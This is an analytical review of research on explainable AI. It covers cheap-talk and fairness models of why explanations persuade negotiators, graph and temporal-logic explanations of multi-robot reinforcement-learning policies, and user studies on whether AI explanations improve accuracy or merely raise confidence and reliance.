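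The slides contain no averages and no mention of a placebo, and Kraus's publication list, which runs to early 2026, has no title matching the study. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) describe a later mediator, built from language models, that prepares people before they negotiate. They compared it with professional human mediators but did not test whether explaining a proposal makes people more likely to accept it. The mediator's excessive affirmation fell from 36.6% to 16.8%, the human level, after they refined its instructions.

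Kraus asked in the lecture why explanations help at all if they are what game theorists call cheap talk. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) defines cheap talk as messages that do not affect anybody's payoffs, from a sender who cannot commit to a strategy. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that such messages carry no information in a model where every type of sender wants the listener to cooperate. Honest and dishonest senders would both choose whichever message worked best, so a rational listener ignores what they say. Kraus's example was "Total friendship will decrease", the short explanation from the wedding experiment. A program that only wanted quiet guests could say this about any seating plan.

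It may be easy to explain why the guest believes the message, at least in experiments, since participants have little reason to suspect researchers of lying. In the voting study, they could even check the reasons against the study's table, so those messages were not cheap talk in the strict sense. It is harder to explain why the message matters to her, because a purely selfish guest who believes it is still seated at the same bad table.

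Kraus's answer is that people are not purely selfish. The lecture sketches a model in which a person's utility depends partly on what he or she thinks is fair, what others think is fair, how fairly others act and what they will think of him or her. The example in the slides is

f = α × (g − E(b)) / (σ(b) + 1).

Here g is the level of fairness the person adopts, E(b) is the level they believe is the norm, and the weight α is how much they care. The slides do not define σ(b), but in the usual notation it would be the standard deviation of b, or how uncertain the person is about the norm. Adding 1 prevents division by zero.

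An example with invented numbers shows how a message could change a negotiator's choice. She can insist on the nearest bus stop, which has a fairness of 4, or accept the mediator's proposal, which meets the norm and gains her nothing. She believes the norm is 7, with a σ(b) of 2, and α is 2, so insisting gives f = 2 × (4 − 7) / 3 = −2. If the nearer stop is worth 3 to her, and the two amounts simply add up, she gains 1 by insisting, so she insists. If a message makes her certain of the norm, σ(b) drops to 0 and f falls to −6, so she does better to accept. A message that doubled α instead would bring f to −4, which is also enough to change her mind.

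According to the slides, explanations can give people a common belief about the norm, or they can change α. The first effect seems to fit a mediator who addresses all the parties together. It fits the other experiments less well, because their participants had no reason to think that anyone else had read the same message. The voting study fits the second effect better. Participants could have worked out every fact in its explanations from the table, so the explanations may have succeeded by directing attention to the winner's merits. However, working out those facts for participants also informs them, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

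The slides leave open how a message changes α, but suggest that it may change which considerations a person has in mind. Bicchieri and Sontuoso had already proposed something similar in *I Cannot Cheat on You after We Talk* (2015). In their account, people cooperate more in experimental games if they can talk first because relevant talk shifts their focus to what a social norm requires.

Kraus presented the model as ongoing work and named Yonatan Aumann, also of Bar-Ilan University, alongside it. No title on the publication list suggests that they completed it. The nearest is *Voter Priming Campaigns* (2024), by Shaki, Aumann and Kraus, in which campaign messages change how much weight voters give to different issues. This resembles changing α, with political issues in place of fairness, but the effect of the messages is an assumption in that paper's model. The paper also shows that messages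 can have this effect without explaining anything. A candidate who keeps talking about crime may win votes without telling anybody anything new about it. Satisfaction ratings alone cannot rule out that an explanation of a timetable works the same way, because a teacher could answer "4" whether the explanation taught them something or merely shifted their attention.

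## Experiments that test understanding and accuracy

Researchers can test whether an explanation has taught people anything by asking them questions they could not have answered without it. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) did this for teams of search-and-rescue robots in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and went on to write two further papers together. In the abstract of the 2023 lecture, Kraus and colleagues list this work as a case of xMASE. Unlike the people in the timetable and election cases, the robots share a goal, and the explanation is for an operator who wants to know what they will do rather than for someone who has lost out.

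### Turning a policy into a graph

The robots learn by trial and error in simulation, where they receive rewards for completing tasks. The result is a policy that gives the probability of each combination of actions for every combination of the robots' situations. Nobody can read such a policy directly, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots.

Boggess and colleagues reduce the policy to a graph. A user lists a few yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim or completed the rescue, and the program groups all situations with the same answers into one abstract state. It then estimates the probability of each transition between abstract states by counting how often it happens in simulations of the trained robots. Three robots with six features each could produce 2¹⁸ = 262,144 abstract states, but in the paper's example the trained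 team reached only 63, with 577 transitions between them.

That is still too much to show anyone, so the program looks for the most probable route from the start to the end of the mission. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each step with probability p has length −log p, the most probable route is also the shortest, and a standard route-finding algorithm can find it. From that route, the program keeps only the moments when robots complete tasks and puts them in a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage.

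### "Why not this plan?"

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) shows how a program can respond when a user expected a different plan. In the paper's example, Robots II and III fight a fire, Robots I and II remove an obstacle, and then Robots I and III rescue a victim. The user asks why Robots I and II don't remove the obstacle first, so that Robot I can rescue the victim alone before Robots II and III fight the fire.

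The program translates this plan into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events:

P>0 [◇(obstacle by I and II ∧ ◇(victim by I ∧ ◇(fire by II and III)))]

Here ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and P>0 means the probability is above zero. The formula is true if the graph contains at least one route on which the three events happen in this order. A model checker, a program that searches such graphs exhaustively, looks for such a route. If it finds one, the user learns that the plan is feasible.

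If the check fails, the robots might still be able to follow the plan, because the graph contains only behaviour that came up in simulation. The program therefore runs more simulations. It scores each state by how many steps of the user's plan the robots completed on the way there, and starts from the states with the highest scores. When scores are equal, it starts from the least explored state. It abandons routes that already break the plan. In the paper's experiments, the program ran ten extra simulations of up to 50 steps each and then checked the plan again. If the second check also fails, the robots would probably never follow the plan, but this is not certain.

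To explain the failure, the program finds the first task in the plan that no route reaches. It compares the states in which robots complete that task with all other states, and uses a standard method for simplifying logical formulas to find the shortest description of the difference. A template turns this description into a sentence. In the example, the robots remove the obstacle only after fighting the fire, so the first sentence is that they must fight the fire first. The program corrects the plan and checks it again. Now the rescue fails, and the second sentence is that Robot I needs Robot III's help to rescue the victim. Once the program adds Robot III, the plan is feasible and the explanation is complete.

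The words "must" and "needs" are too strong, because the method shows only that the robots never act otherwise under the policy they learned. The fire may block the way to the obstacle, or the robots may simply have learned to fight the fire first. Both would produce the same graph, but an operator who could retrain the robots would want to know which is true.

### What people could work out, and what they thought of it

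In the 2022 study, 116 people answered questions about the robots after seeing either the chart or an animation of the same run, the most probable one. They also answered questions using written explanations of particular decisions. For the question of when the drone rescues the victim, the new method produced the explanation that the drone and one of the two ground robots must both have detected the victim. The explanation from the comparison method, adapted from work on single robots, left out the need for a partner and included whether a ground robot had detected the fire.

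In the 2023 study, 88 people read why one plan would fail and then judged whether another would work. The comparison explanations gave only the first reason for the failure.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Boggess, Kraus and Feng extended the approach to robots that each follow their own policy, see only their surroundings and share no clock. It may therefore be impossible to tell which of two robots finished first. The program records only the orderings it can establish and marks the other conditions with "may", as in "task B may need to be completed". The summaries used for comparison showed each robot's behaviour separately. Only 20 people took part in the study of summaries, and 21 in the study of written explanations.

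In all these studies, participants rated from 1 to 5 how satisfying, detailed, complete and useful for action the explanations were. On the same scale, they rated how much the explanations helped them understand and how well the explanations showed whether the robots were reliable and trustworthy.

| Experiment | Correct answers, new method | Correct answers, comparison | Ratings significantly higher for new method |
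|---|---|---|---|
| Charts or animations, 2022 | 1.8 of 2 | 0.9 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Written explanations, 2022 | 5.2 of 6 | 2.3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Reasons why a plan fails, 2023 | 3.1 of 4 | 0.6 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| Summaries of decentralized teams, 2026 | 4.25 of 6 | 3.1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |

All four differences in correct answers were statistically significant. In the 2026 study of written explanations, people also did significantly better on all three types of question, and all seven ratings were higher.

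The comparisons were not very demanding, however. In one question from 2023, the new plan differed from the robots' own only in that Robot III did not help with the rescue. Participants who had read only about the fire could not have known that this plan would fail. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would have averaged 2 correct answers out of 4, so a score of 0.6 suggests that the partial explanation misled people or left them choosing "not sure". The experiment is good evidence that leaving out a reason does harm, but weaker evidence that people understood the robots well.

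The ratings often did not reflect these differences. People who saw the animations answered half as many questions correctly as people who saw the charts, but gave about the same ratings on everything except completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants liked watching the robots move. In 2023, people did not rate the partial explanations as significantly less complete. The researchers say this was probably because participants did not know how many things were wrong with the plan. In the 2026 study of summaries, telling participants how many questions they had answered correctly before they gave their ratings did not help much, and they still rated only completeness higher.

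The ratings did rise along with the scores in both studies of written explanations for particular decisions. The comparison explanations in those studies contained a lot of irrelevant material, which readers may notice more easily than a missing reason.

Complete and honest explanations can also be useless. For a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the 2026 method produced explanations with 153 conditions, all marked "may". The participants read nothing like this, because their written explanations covered only four robots and four tasks.

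A study of advice to taxi drivers had the opposite result, with much better ratings but no clear gain in performance. In *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which Kraus co-wrote, 28 people played a game in which a program advised them where to drive next. One part of the program predicted the demand for taxis and another turned the prediction into advice. The ADESSE explanation was a map coloured by expected demand relative to the number of free taxis, with an arrow in each square showing the program's advice. Darker arrows meant a larger gap in expected reward between the best and worst moves. Players could also see which facts had most influenced the predictions. The comparison explanation was five separate maps of what had influenced the advice.

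With ADESSE, all seven ratings were significantly higher and players took 27% less time to choose. They also earned more on average (98.18 against 90.18). The abstract lists this among the findings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The researchers recorded how often players followed the advice but do not report it with the other results, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped players judge the advice or only accept it faster.

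### Confidence and accuracy

In experiments with puzzles, researchers know when the AI is wrong, so they can separate these two possibilities and check whether people feel more confident, or give higher ratings, when an explanation has actually helped them. Puzzles cannot show whether an explanation of a fair compromise is a good one, because they have right answers and only one person has to decide.

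Cohen, Feng, Kraus and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments for *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*. Calibrated reliance means following an AI's answer when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, and they earned more for correct answers.

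| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate but no more confident. The explanation that followed did not improve accuracy further, though it was accompanied by a small, statistically significant rise in confidence. The explanation may not have caused that rise, because it always came last and nobody took a third look at a puzzle without one. Participants were also much less accurate than the AI had been in the past, so many of them must have rejected correct answers even after seeing the explanations.

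In the second experiment, 100 people each tried ten hard puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six of them. One group of 20 worked without the AI and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a language model's explanation, a heat map, or the probability the AI gave to each option. These groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences between them.

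The third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Its 80 participants formed four groups. One group saw only the AI's answer, while each of the others also saw either a language model's explanation, an explanation written by experts, or probabilities. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| AI's answer shown with | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
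|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions: nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions: expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

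Overall accuracy is 0.6 times the first percentage plus 0.4 times the second. Always accepting the AI's answer would give an accuracy of 60%, and even the best group did no better than that on the visual puzzles.

On the visual puzzles, people given language-model explanations made about 13 corrections in 80 chances, compared with 30 in 80 for people given probabilities. The explanations may not have caused this gap. The differences among the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the two groups in the table saw different puzzles and answers from different AI models, so one model's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot.

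On the logic questions, people who saw language-model explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. People also rated these explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, although the differences in trust were not significant. It is less certain that the explanations helped people catch mistakes, because the paper gives the same test result for correction rates as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error. Even with the best explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

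Cohen and colleagues originally called the paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and concluded that explanations in words can make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. The current version concludes only that the best kind of support depends on the task, which fits the evidence better. In the experiment on visual puzzles, confidence rose but accuracy did not. However, explanations did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the three experiments, and on the logic questions they raised it by 24 percentage points compared with the answer alone.

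The earlier version suggested that results differed between the tasks because people have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, whereas an explanation of a logic question is in the same form as the question. Probabilities, by contrast, gave people little help on the logic questions in deciding when to doubt the language model, because it often reported a very high probability for its answer whether it was right or wrong.

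Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been highest if people had been consulted less. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of a program that accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability was more than 10 percentage points above that of the next option, and otherwise used the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The program would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than people did, but rejected far fewer correct answers.

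### Persuasive explanations

An independent experiment found more support for the original worry. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and an AI's prediction. For each task, three of the four groups also read a language model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

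The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. They affected how often people followed the AI, but only the neutral explanations produced a clearly significant increase. Extreme persuasion was less effective, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it.

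The language model was GPT-4o, which is old by late-2026 standards. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect the newer models to change the results much.

The difference between this experiment and the one with logic questions may be due to whether readers can check the explanation. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. But a table of facts about a student does not determine whether the student will pass, so a reader can judge only whether the argument sounds plausible. Readers often cannot check explanations of timetables either. Alice can check that Bob is unavailable at 8am only if she can see his hours, which the system may have good reason to keep private.
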